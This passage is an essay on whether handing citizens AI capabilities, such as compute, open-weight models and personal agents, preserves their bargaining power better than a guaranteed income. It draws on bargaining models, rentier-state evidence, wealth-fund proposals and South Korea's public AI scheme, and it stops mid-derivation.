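# Distributing AI capabilities rather than income to preserve citizens' bargaining power

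## What gives ordinary people bargaining power, and how could AI take it away?

Capability sharing is a proposal to keep ordinary citizens influential when artificial intelligence (AI) does most of the work. Citizens would control some of the AI themselves, whether the machines, the trained systems, or the software assistants that run on them. Under the more familiar proposal, income sharing, a government or company controls the AI and gives people part of what it produces, as money or goods. Rulers and firms have listened to ordinary people largely because they needed them, and both proposals respond to the worry that AI may end that need.

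A party's bargaining power is what it can secure from another because of their outside options, meaning what each would get if they failed to agree. A plumber with three other customers waiting has a good outside option and can hold out for a higher fee. A customer with a flooded kitchen will pay that fee if there is no other plumber in town, because the customer's outside option is bad.

### Two citizens

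Anna and Ben are hypothetical neighbours in a country where AI has taken most paid jobs, including theirs. Anna receives a monthly government payment funded by taxes on AI companies. Ben gets no payment, but he owns a computer and runs an AI on it that keeps the books for a few small businesses and recently contested his tax bill. In an ordinary month, the two may live equally well.

Compute means the chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run AI. Training produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A model has open weights if anyone can download that file and run it without the developer's permission. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, and is usually a model joined to software that lets it read files, send messages and check its own results.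 Ben's agent uses an open-weight model on his own compute, so no company can switch it off remotely. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that if individuals could run human-level AI on their own computers, the leading AI companies could no longer coerce people by threatening to cut off service.

Anna can buy AI services with her payment and might save up for a machine like Ben's, but the gap between them matters most when somebody powerful wants them to give way. A government can stop Anna's payment without losing anything it needs from her. Ben keeps his agent and his customers, at least until someone takes the machine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national policy for advanced AI, proposes giving everyone something like Ben's position. The state would give each person a unique key to a portion of compute, which only that person could activate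 or lease to others. The paper compares the resulting leverage to that of workers who can withhold their labour. Whether the comparison holds depends on why withholding labour gave workers leverage.

### What the powerful needed from people

A state needs people to produce things it can tax, pay the tax, fight, and carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that this dependence explains much of states' good behaviour and may matter more than elections. The paper draws on the social scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for these resources. Governments had reason to build schools when they wanted a skilled workforce, and to extend political rights when they wanted a motivated mass army. Even routine tax collection relies mostly on voluntary compliance, because constant coercion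 would cost too much.

Each of those needs gave people something to refuse. Workers on strike lose their wages, but the owner loses the output of the whole plant and still has to pay for the building. A strike is more threatening when more people join and when they are harder to replace. Soldiers and police have a stronger form of this power, since a ruler who orders them to fire on a crowd from their own towns cannot be sure that they will. Even dictators face this problem because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* points out, a totalitarian state still has to staff its security services with human beings.

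Refusal could have an effect even when it was rare. Carvalho, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, describes European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries transferring wealth and power to democratic states to prevent riots and strikes. Unrest endangered the elites personally and stopped the factories.

AI could weaken each kind of refusal. If machines produce most of the output, most tax revenue comes from their owners. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers and police who must agree to carry out an order. Software that processes permits replaces officials who could resign in protest. There is some evidence of AI's effect in policing. Carvalho cites work by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after civil unrest and that the purchases quelled it. This evidence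 covers only one technology in one autocracy, but it means the mechanism is not purely hypothetical.

### The arithmetic of an agreement

A standard bargaining model, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash in 1950, puts numbers on all this. Suppose that a ruler and the citizens can produce a total output *S* by cooperating. If they fail to agree, the ruler gets *R* and the citizens get *C*. Cooperation therefore adds *S* − *R* − *C*. Under an equal split, each side receives its outside option plus half of what cooperation adds:

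citizens' share = *C* + (*S* − *R* − *C*) / 2

The rule applies only where cooperation produces more than the two outside options combined. If it produces less, at least one side does better by taking its outside option.

In a simple example, the ruler and the citizens produce 100 together. Without the citizens, the ruler could still get 20, perhaps from a few mines with foreign crews. Without the ruler, the citizens could get 10 by farming and trading among themselves. Cooperation therefore adds 70. If the two sides split that gain equally, the citizens receive 10 + 35 = 45 and the ruler receives 20 + 35 = 55.

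If AI automates the economy, the ruler can get 95 without the citizens, and the citizens' fallback drops to 0 because the land and equipment they would have used now serve the automated sector. Cooperation adds only 5. Splitting that gain equally leaves the citizens with 2.5 and the ruler with 97.5.

Rearranging the formula gives (*S* + *C* − *R*) / 2, so the citizens' share falls by half a unit for each unit added to the ruler's outside option or lost from their own. Of the 42.5 units they lose in the example, 37.5 come from the improvement in the ruler's outside option, which requires no confiscation, and 5 come from the decline in theirs.

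The example also assumes that output stays at 100, but AI might multiply it. If output grew twentyfold, a 2.5 per cent share would be worth 50, more than the 45 the citizens started with. People could therefore grow richer while losing nearly all their bargaining power.

The model leaves out several things that can move the real outcome a long way from 2.5. Law can bind an official who would gain by ignoring it. Norms and conscience lead some people in power to think that citizens deserve a decent life whether or not they are useful. "The ruler" is made up of many ministers, generals, party factions and firms, and a losing faction may seek public support against its rivals. "The citizens" are also many people who have to coordinate, since a worker who strikes alone usually gets fired. And nothing guarantees an equal split. But the model gives a reason to expect that citizens will have to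 depend more on law and conscience as the ruler's need for them shrinks.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) turn this reasoning into a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that states, corporations and other powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people generate taxes or profits, and because they affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats.

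Governments provide a good deal of what they do in the hope of a return. Schools, roads, reliable courts and safety nets make people more productive, and productive people pay more tax. Firms likewise invest in workers they cannot easily replace, which is why Silicon Valley companies have offered their engineers free gourmet meals and done their laundry. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, investing in people will no longer bring that return, and Drago and Laine expect governments and firms to stop doing it. In reply to the common objection that people will still prefer humans for some jobs, they argue that even if parents go on preferring human teachers, that preference does not give a state any reason to fund schools.

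Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or another resource rather than taxes on their people's work. Economists speak of a "resource curse" because many resource-rich countries grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil does not need an educated population to tax. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil because an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, and because oil runs out, which gives even an autocrat some reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them.

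Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies push the corporate share in ordinary democracies towards those oil shares, that is a sign, on this account, that the curse is taking hold.

The Democratic Republic of Congo is a weak example for the essays' argument about oil states. It has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, and about 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, and the World Bank, in the passage that Drago and Laine quote, blames the poverty on a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule.

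The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine also quote, offer a more useful comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the regime, arguing that rulers who face a credible danger of revolt buy off the population with welfare.

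Resource income does not by itself make people poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which restates the rentier argument for AI, goes too far in listing Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. But Oman still fits the bargaining model fairly well, because its people gained when their ruler had something to fear from them. Drago and Laine are not much reassured by this, since a ruler can withdraw such concessions once the danger passes, and they expect AI to help states detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones.

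The worry predates these essays, and people inside the AI industry share it. In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel observed that early states with democratic features tended to lose them as they grew or fell under larger powers, and asked whether the modern rise of democracy would last. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose that economic leverage, he wrote, democracy's implicit social contract might stop working.

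### Reasons for doubt

In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader rejected the oil comparison, objecting that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for their contrast to prove anything about institutions. A reply from the authors' side quoted the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that the source of a state's revenue shapes what kind of state it becomes. Karl's argument supplies a mechanism with respectable scholarly support, but it does not isolate the effect of revenue from the countries' other differences. The objection therefore holds for that pair, though it is weaker for Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Another reader thought the economic effects too slow to deserve priority over AI-enabled coups, lobbying or propaganda. The response was that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, and that propaganda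 is a separate large problem, which the essays address only in passing.

A bigger uncertainty is how long human labour will stay valuable. Amodei answers several arguments that it will last. Companies may adopt AI slowly, but he thinks this will only delay the disruption, and he expects half of entry-level white-collar jobs to be disrupted within one to five years. Workers may move into physical jobs, but he argues that AI will speed up robotics. Some tasks may need a human touch. He is less sure about this argument, but doubts there are enough such tasks to employ nearly everyone.

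The remaining argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the stronger party has limited time and does best to spend it where its lead is greatest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even a small cost of trading with people could wipe out the gain, and that wages might be very low. The second point matters more for bargaining power, because even if comparative advantage guarantees that somebody will pay something for human work, the buyer may not much mind going without it.

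Estimates of the timing vary widely. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Drago and Laine cite, wages collapse as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks to nothing. In another run, that share falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover. The researcher Matthew Barnett, whom they also quote, put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. On those odds, there is a serious chance that human labour will stay valuable for a long time, which would give citizens time to use the leverage they still have. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. But most people could lose their leverage well before everyone does. If an automated economy still depended on a few thousand technicians,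 those technicians could strike very effectively, but other people would have little effect by refusing to work.

Democratic habits might also outlast the conditions that produced them. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, and they cite the best evidence for this, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti. It found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states which were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, a stable democracy since 1905, later found oil and built a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident. These precedents suggest that a rich democracy could keep its courts, press and elections if they are working well when AI arrives.

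The Norwegian precedent covers only part of the problem, though. Most of Norway's state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the government has always needed Norwegians to staff its offices and its army. Oil made the state less dependent on its people for revenue, but AI could also make it less dependent on them for work and military service. Drago and Laine add that states compete, so one that spends heavily on people who contribute nothing may fall behind one that does not. How much that matters depends on the cost. If AI makes a country many times richer, providing a decent living for everyone might take too small a share of output to decide any contest between states.

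People also disagree about what sustained democracy. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, a recent book by Acemoglu says the "main promise" of liberal democracy was shared prosperity, on top of elections and constitutional rights. If that is right, a government that keeps sharing the gains from AI might also keep its democracy, and Anna's monthly payment could give her much of the protection her job did. But on Drago and Laine's account, her job protected her because somebody needed her work, and nobody needs her to receive a payment.

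## Why might a guaranteed income not be enough?

Anna's monthly payment is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular sum that a government pays to everyone without conditions. No country has yet adopted one permanently. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the policies that economists have proposed for a heavily automated economy, and lists simplicity and equal access among UBI's widely accepted advantages. In the trials it reviews, basic income generally improved people's well-being and did little to discourage them from working.

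Cash also lets people decide what they need. If a government gave everyone a computer, some people would already have one and others would never use it. People who rent an AI service can keep it for as long as it is useful and change to a better one next month, while those who bought a machine are left with it. People who would rather own part of the industry can use cash to buy shares. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares in its November 2026 stock market launch for members of the public.

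The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign for a permanent income floor funded by AI's gains, promises that unconditional income will give people "exit power" and bargaining power. This is right when they deal with employers and landlords, because someone who can pay next month's rent can turn down a bad job and wait for a better one. But in a dispute with the government that pays the income, a recipient can fall back only on savings. The freedom to refuse an employer is also worth less in a country where employers rarely need anyone.

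### The trouble with promises

A guaranteed income lasts only while the people who fund it are willing to keep paying, or while somebody can make them. They can escape most of the cost without abolishing it if the payments grow more slowly than the economy. A universal basic income fixed in money terms would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy, so Growiec and colleagues say that governments should tie it to something that grows, such as total output or the stock of capital (the machines, buildings and other assets that firms use in production). They also expect the owners of capital to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than output. Suppose the payments start at 20 per cent of national output and grow by 3 per cent a year, while output grows by 10 per cent. After twenty years the payments are about 80 per cent larger, so recipients may not feel cheated, but the payments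 have fallen to about 5 per cent of output.

The risk that those in power will stop paying a guaranteed income is an example of what economists call a commitment problem. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) gives a standard account. In its model, a rich elite governs a poor majority who can revolt only when conditions occasionally favour them. The elite can offer transfers to prevent a revolt, but it will stop paying when the danger passes, and the poor know this. If dangerous periods come often, the poor can still believe the promise, because the elite will soon have to pay again. If they are rare, transfers are not enough, and the elite gives the poor the vote, which lets them set taxes in the quiet years too. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) lists other ways to make the promise last, including constitutional social rights and automatic stabilisers (benefits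 that rise in a recession without a new decision). Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back, since excluding people is costly once they have formed parties. AI that made revolt hopeless would put that assumption in doubt, and in the model an elite that never fears a revolt makes no transfers.

### From charity to the off switch

If people cannot rely on whoever pays their guaranteed income, they might want some control over the capital that generates it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research institute Epoch AI, arrange the main proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much of that control each one gives people. They leave aside how much money a government raises and how it raises it.

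Philanthropy is at the weak end of the range of guarantees. The owners of the robots give away some of their income each year because the other owners, whose cooperation they value, expect it. Everyone else controls nothing. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this, since a shock or a new deal among the owners could end it. Individual gifts may still be enormous: each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake in the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

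Under a UBI, citizens can influence firms by voting, because they elect the lawmakers who can tax and regulate any firm that does business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns shares in firms, adds a second way to influence them, because the state can also vote as a shareholder. The fund keeps receiving dividends if a firm moves abroad.

American politicians and executives took up the idea of such a fund in 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as before, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. That month he also outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth, Fortune (2026) reported. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a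 one-time tax. His Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump also supported giving Americans a stake, Tom's Hardware reported.

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block corporate decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This could give the public meaningful influence over AI companies as long as the government answers to the public, but a president who already controlled Congress would also gain considerable power over the AI industry.

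Under universal basic capital, people own shares directly, vote them and collect the dividends, without the state as an intermediary. Growiec and colleagues add that holders must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. A share may also carry very little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share belonging to the co-founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a separate trust elects most of the board. The public's shares together carry at most 49.9 per cent of those votes, however many people buy them. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual, but many companies have shares with unequal voting rights. Lichtenberg reports that 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock,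 against about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades.

At the strong end, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen legal title to some valuable equipment, fitted with a "kill switch" that lets the owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Even if robots did all the work, people could switch some of them off, much as workers can strike. Trammell and Ho offer this example to show how far control could go. They admit that it may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed scheme would be immensely dangerous, since the equipment might include critical infrastructure. Capability sharing belongs near this end because Ben can tell his AI what to do, while a shareholder has a claim on the profits of an AI that somebody else directs.

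Trammell and Ho acknowledge that control has more than one dimension. A wealth fund that voted as a block might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders could. Whether a fund or individual shares would protect people better therefore depends on whom they need protection from. An elected government with a large block of votes is a strong ally against a company. To protect themselves from the government, people need something that works without its cooperation, and it is not obvious that shares do, since shareholders rely on the courts just as pensioners do.

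### Would the rich keep paying?

Trammell and Ho think the case against UBI may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour is not highly valued, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho see no inherent reason why such payments could not continue indefinitely. They suggest that taxpayers enforce payment on one another, whether or not anyone needs the recipients' work. A rich person who cheats on tax faces a legal system funded by other rich people's taxes, and those people keep paying because the same system would punish them too.

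Pensioners do have ties to the economy that Anna and her neighbours would lack, though. Their children have jobs and might have to support them if the state did not. Nearly every worker expects to grow old, so workers who back pensions are partly protecting their own future income. Pensioners also live and vote among people whose labour is needed. If a government abolished pensions, those people could oppose it at work as well as at the polls.

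The support given to disabled people who have never worked and have no family is harder for sceptics of a guaranteed income to explain. It seems to owe a lot to law and conscience, which is some evidence that these can sustain support without an economic motive. Still, the voters who insist on that support have bargaining power themselves. The record shows that a majority with bargaining power will look after a minority without it, but under full automation a small number of owners would have to keep supporting nearly everyone else.

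Foreign aid comes closer to that arrangement, because the recipients cannot vote in the donor country and the donor seldom needs their work. In 2025 the American government dismantled USAID, its main aid agency, within months. The comparison is loose, since some aid survived with support from both parties and voters may feel more loyalty to fellow citizens than to strangers abroad. But the case still shows that people can depend on a payment to survive and have no way to defend it.

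Mutual policing among taxpayers has another weakness. Owners who punish one another for breaking a rule can sustain it for a long time, even if it leaves everyone else with nothing. Trammell and Ho accept that people might reasonably want a stronger guarantee than a stable arrangement among the wealthy.

### If cash can buy capability, why hand it out?

Even if people would be safer with some control over the machines, that does not mean the government should provide it. Trammell and Ho observe that food matters at least as much as economic security, yet it is not obvious that governments should give poor people food stamps rather than money. With a large enough UBI, people could buy voting shares, a family farm or a computer like Ben's, and anyone who trusted the payments to continue could spend the money on something else.

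In the framework that Growiec and colleagues use, a government that taxes capital and pays out the proceeds equally can produce much the same income distribution as one that spreads ownership, provided that the payments keep up with capital income and owners do not evade the tax. The case for distributing AI capabilities therefore has to rest largely on what people can do with them besides collect an income.

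Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital in kind, and some are stronger than others when the capital is AI. The first is that people may save too little or invest badly because they grew up in a world where they could live on wages and trust the state. This is a weak reason to give them computers. Computers lose value quickly, and a prudent Anna might well decide to rent one. The handout also protects her from bad financial decisions only if she cannot sell the computer, because otherwise she has in effect received cash. A ban on selling would stop her from squandering the money, but also from using it to pay for an operation.

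A better reason is that one person's control of capital affects other people. Trammell and Ho worry that in a world of self-replicating drones, the wealthiest could turn their machines into political power. They compare widespread ownership of capital to widespread gun ownership, which the American Founders argued would protect both the owners and their neighbours from oppression. If that is right, people left to themselves will buy too little independence. Suppose that in a country of ten million, owning a machine costs Anna $600 a year more than renting the same AI, and she would pay $200 a year for the independence. Suppose her ownership also makes every other resident safer, by an amount worth a hundredth of a cent a year to each. Those benefits add up to about $1,000, so the purchase is worth about $1,200 for an extra cost of $600, but Anna will not make it because only $200 of the benefit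 goes to her.

This is their strongest reason for distributing AI rather than income, but it depends on whether that hundredth of a cent is a gain or a loss. If Anna's machine also makes it easier for someone to defraud her neighbours or attack a hospital's computers, the same calculation could give the government a reason to discourage the purchase. Even if the overall effect is a gain, a subsidy might work as well as giving machines away, since the government needs only enough independent machines in the country, not one in every home.

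The remaining reason is economies of scale. A state can buy some things more cheaply in bulk, and a large fund can invest in private companies that would not deal with small savers. It might also install kill switches faster than millions of small shareholders could persuade companies to do it. AI is cheaper to provide at scale too, because a data centre can share its chips among many users, while a machine that Ben uses for an hour a day sits idle for the other twenty-three. This is a good reason for the state to buy AI on people's behalf. But whoever runs the data centre can shut people out of it, so the cheapest way to provide AI may leave them as dependent as Anna is now.

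Trammell and Ho's comparison with food stamps also assumes that the good is for sale. Anna can buy as many Anthropic shares as she can afford, but she cannot buy the co-founders' special share. Even a public fund that acquired half of the ordinary voting shares would have only about a quarter of the votes, unless the law also dealt with the special share. The same problem could arise with AI itself if developers rented out their best systems but never sold them. People could then pay to use those systems only on the developers' terms, and a government that wanted them to have more would have to bargain or legislate for it.

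### Acting before the leverage goes

Timing may matter as much as the form of the transfer. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish redistribution, which transfers income after the economy has distributed it unequally, from "predistribution", which spreads the things that earn income beforehand. They fear that by the time mass unemployment makes the case for a universal basic income obvious, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid the tax, and everyone else too weak to insist on a decent payment.

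This argument for moving early applies to cash as well. Huang and Manning accept that a UBI could be predistributive if it came soon enough for people to buy technology and build up their abilities, but they doubt that voters will support a large enough UBI until jobs have already gone. Their suggestions include training in the use of AI, a basic allocation of compute for everyone, and funds that give citizens a stake in AI companies. A trucking company, for example, might contribute shares in return for permission to run driverless trucks, which would give the drivers it replaced part ownership of the business.

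One of their precedents is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans and, they say, helped create the largest middle class in American history. It fits the argument about timing well, since Congress passed it while the country still needed millions of soldiers. It fits less well as a precedent for training people to use AI, because a veteran's degree paid off when employers wanted educated workers, and AI may remove that demand.

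Growiec and colleagues' model suggests what would keep its value instead. They write output as

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

where *K* is physical capital, including chips and robots, and *G* combines human thinking, *H*, with AI software. Production needs both the equipment and the thinking. While some essential tasks still require people, human work keeps a share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, software can spread to whatever hardware exists, and hardware becomes the scarce ingredient. In the long run its share of income approaches 100 per cent, and the shares of human work and AI software approach zero. If so, a citizen who had AI training and a free model but no chips would own the two things that earned almost nothing.

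Nobody knows how far automation will go, so it is hard to decide what to hand out early. Growiec and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's point that widely held shares in AI companies would act as insurance against this uncertainty. The shares would be worth most if AI companies captured much of what workers used to earn, and least if AI fell short of expectations, in which case most people would still have their wages. A computer handed out by a government today would be worse insurance, because it might be too slow to be much use by the time its owner needed it.

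## What could be handed out, and who could take it back?

A government that wanted to put Anna in Ben's position could pay for her account with an AI company, reserve time for her on the chips in a data centre, or buy her a computer. She might not notice the difference for most everyday tasks, but the choice affects who can cut her off and whether she can sell what she has.

| Form | What the holder can do | Who can cut it off or alter it | Cost | Can the holder sell it? |
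|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised account with a provider | Use the provider's models within its rules | The provider, or the government that pays | Roughly $15 to $20 a month, plus heavy use | Usually not |
| Personal entitlement to compute | Use a fixed share of machine time, for any model the scheme allows | The data centre's operator, or whoever keeps the register of entitlements | Depends on the share; the funder forgoes the rent on those chips | Yes, unless the law forbids it |
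| Publicly run compute and models | Use a shared service, or apply for machine time | The public body in charge, or the government that funds it | Chips, power and staff, at taxpayers' expense | No |
| Open weights on rented machines | Choose a model, modify it and move it elsewhere | The rental company controls the machine; nobody can recall the file | A few dollars an hour for a high-end chip | Copies of the model, if its licence allows |
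| Open weights on one's own hardware | Run and modify a model, even offline | Someone who takes the machine or cuts its power | About $1,000 for small models, many times that for the largest | Yes |
| Agent trained to serve one user | Delegate paperwork, negotiations and paid work | Whoever trains it, or whoever controls the machine it runs on | One of the above, plus the training | Its work, yes; the agent itself may hold the owner's secrets |

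### Accounts at the state's expense

Governments have mostly tried the first form, which is the simplest to hand out and the easiest to take away. In May 2026 Malta began offering all its citizens a free year of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid service, if they finish a University of Malta course on AI (OpenAI, 2026). They can choose Microsoft 365 Copilot instead (Thian, *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*). Seoul's city government offers more choice to far fewer people. *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools* (Lee, 2026) reported that 1,000 members of the city's learning platform would get nine paid models. People with several providers can leave one that changes its rules, but recipients in both places depend on the government continuing to pay.

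South Korea is due to launch a much larger scheme on 15 December 2026, a free AI service with no usage limits for all 51 million residents. No other country has attempted anything close, according to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026). Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* that three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will run the service, and that users will be able to make reservations and payments by messenger, phone or text. The science minister told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

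The scheme's rules limit the power of any one developer. Nam (2026) reports in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that at least half of the models must be Korean and independently trained, and that each operator must direct at least 30 per cent of its AI usage to Korean models from other companies. But the government chooses the operators and supplies many of the chips. A Korean who used the service to contest a tax bill would depend on the government, the other party in the dispute, to keep it running.

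South Korea is a democracy, so openly cutting off a critic's access would be politically risky. Users would find it harder to notice if the chatbot became less helpful with tax appeals, because they cannot inspect the model or keep an old version. AsiaOne reported that President Lee Jae-myung has also suggested paying people a "data dividend" for records of how they use AI. People would gain some income, but whoever held the records could learn a lot about their plans.

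The scheme runs through 2030, according to *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026). An industry official told Nam that it was unclear how the operators would cover their running costs. OpenAI normally charges American government bodies $15 a month per user before usage fees (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). At that price, accounts for every South Korean would cost about $9 billion a year, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

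OpenAI wants governments to treat this kind of access as a right. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, its head of policy, Lehane (2025), compared AI to electricity and clean water and argued that nobody should be shut out of modern life because they cannot afford it. The right would cover useful free tools, and people should be able to change providers and take their data and preferences with them. Lehane explicitly excluded unmediated access to the most advanced systems.

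OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, kept that limit. In a passage quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it argued that broad participation in the economy should depend on AI that is useful, affordable and private, rather than on the most powerful models. That standard may be sensible for helping people apply for jobs or start businesses, but it is less reassuring for someone in a dispute with an opponent who has the most powerful model.

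Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, regards the proposal as marketing and contrasts it with OpenAI's lobbying. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI had urged the veto, though Salvaggio allows that it may have objected to state-level regulation or the bill's details rather than its aims. Salvaggio also points out that OpenAI moves quickly from schools and libraries that lack AI to public subsidies for the energy its industry needs. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, worries that such private schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies.

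A poor family is better off with a free account than without one, so OpenAI's motives do not settle whether the right is worth having. But the worry about dependence remains even if the company is entirely sincere. Being able to switch protects a user from one bad provider, but not if every provider refuses service or the government tells them all to.

### A share of the machines

On a podcast in 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether the future might look less like universal basic income than "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, TechSpot reported. "You own like part of the productivity," he said, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

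Altman did not give details, and his remarks could describe quite different things. If Anna's slice is a number of GPT-7 answers each month, she has an account she can resell, but OpenAI still decides what the model will refuse to do. If her slice is time on the chips, she might run the same open-weight model as Ben, or a competitor's model.

By 2026 Altman was speaking of "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", in a remark that Weeks quotes. In May, Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* still listed universal basic compute as his preference. But *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that the following month he told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own equity in AI companies, though not the 50 per cent that Sanders proposed. Gardels cites another of Altman's proposals, under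 which large companies would give a public fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year. After ten years the fund would own a substantial stake in each company, between a fifth and a quarter, but this would not give anyone an AI to direct.

Whichever kind of compute Altman meant, the chips would be in somebody's data centre. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A slice of GPT-7's compute could therefore depend on OpenAI, the company that owns the chips, and the government that regulates them both. The personal keys proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* would stop other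 people from using a citizen's share but could not force the operator to keep the machines on.

A government could own the machines instead. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC's AI Factories in Europe already offer publicly supported computing, mainly to researchers and, in Europe, to start-ups and other firms. California's 2025 law SB 53 revived CalCompute and set up a group to plan it. These schemes could help a university laboratory compete with a large company, but they do not give ordinary residents computing time to use as they like.

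Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that public compute and open weights can each fail without the other. If people have open weights but no public machines, chip owners decide who can run the models. If a public cooperative rents out access to closed models, its managers control access instead. One remedy is a cooperative whose rules guarantee access to open-weight models. Members would still depend on whoever allocates the machine time, but they could take the model elsewhere. Lovén also warns that favoured domestic suppliers have tended to gain influence over national AI programmes, which is a risk for South Korea's scheme too.

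### Dividing the world's compute

The world has more than 15 million H100 equivalents of AI chips, a unit based on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If they were divided equally among 8.2 billion people, there would be one H100 equivalent for about every 550 people, and each person would get about 2.6 minutes of chip time a day.

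OpenAI's users already get, on average, about half the computing time that an equal share of every AI chip in the world would give them. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, spent roughly half of that year's compute on serving its products, and had around a billion users. This comes to about 75 seconds of H100 time per user per day.

To turn chip time into agent work, it helps to count tokens, the words and parts of words that models read and write. If the world's chips can write *T* tokens a second, *N* people share them equally, and a working agent writes *r* tokens a second, then

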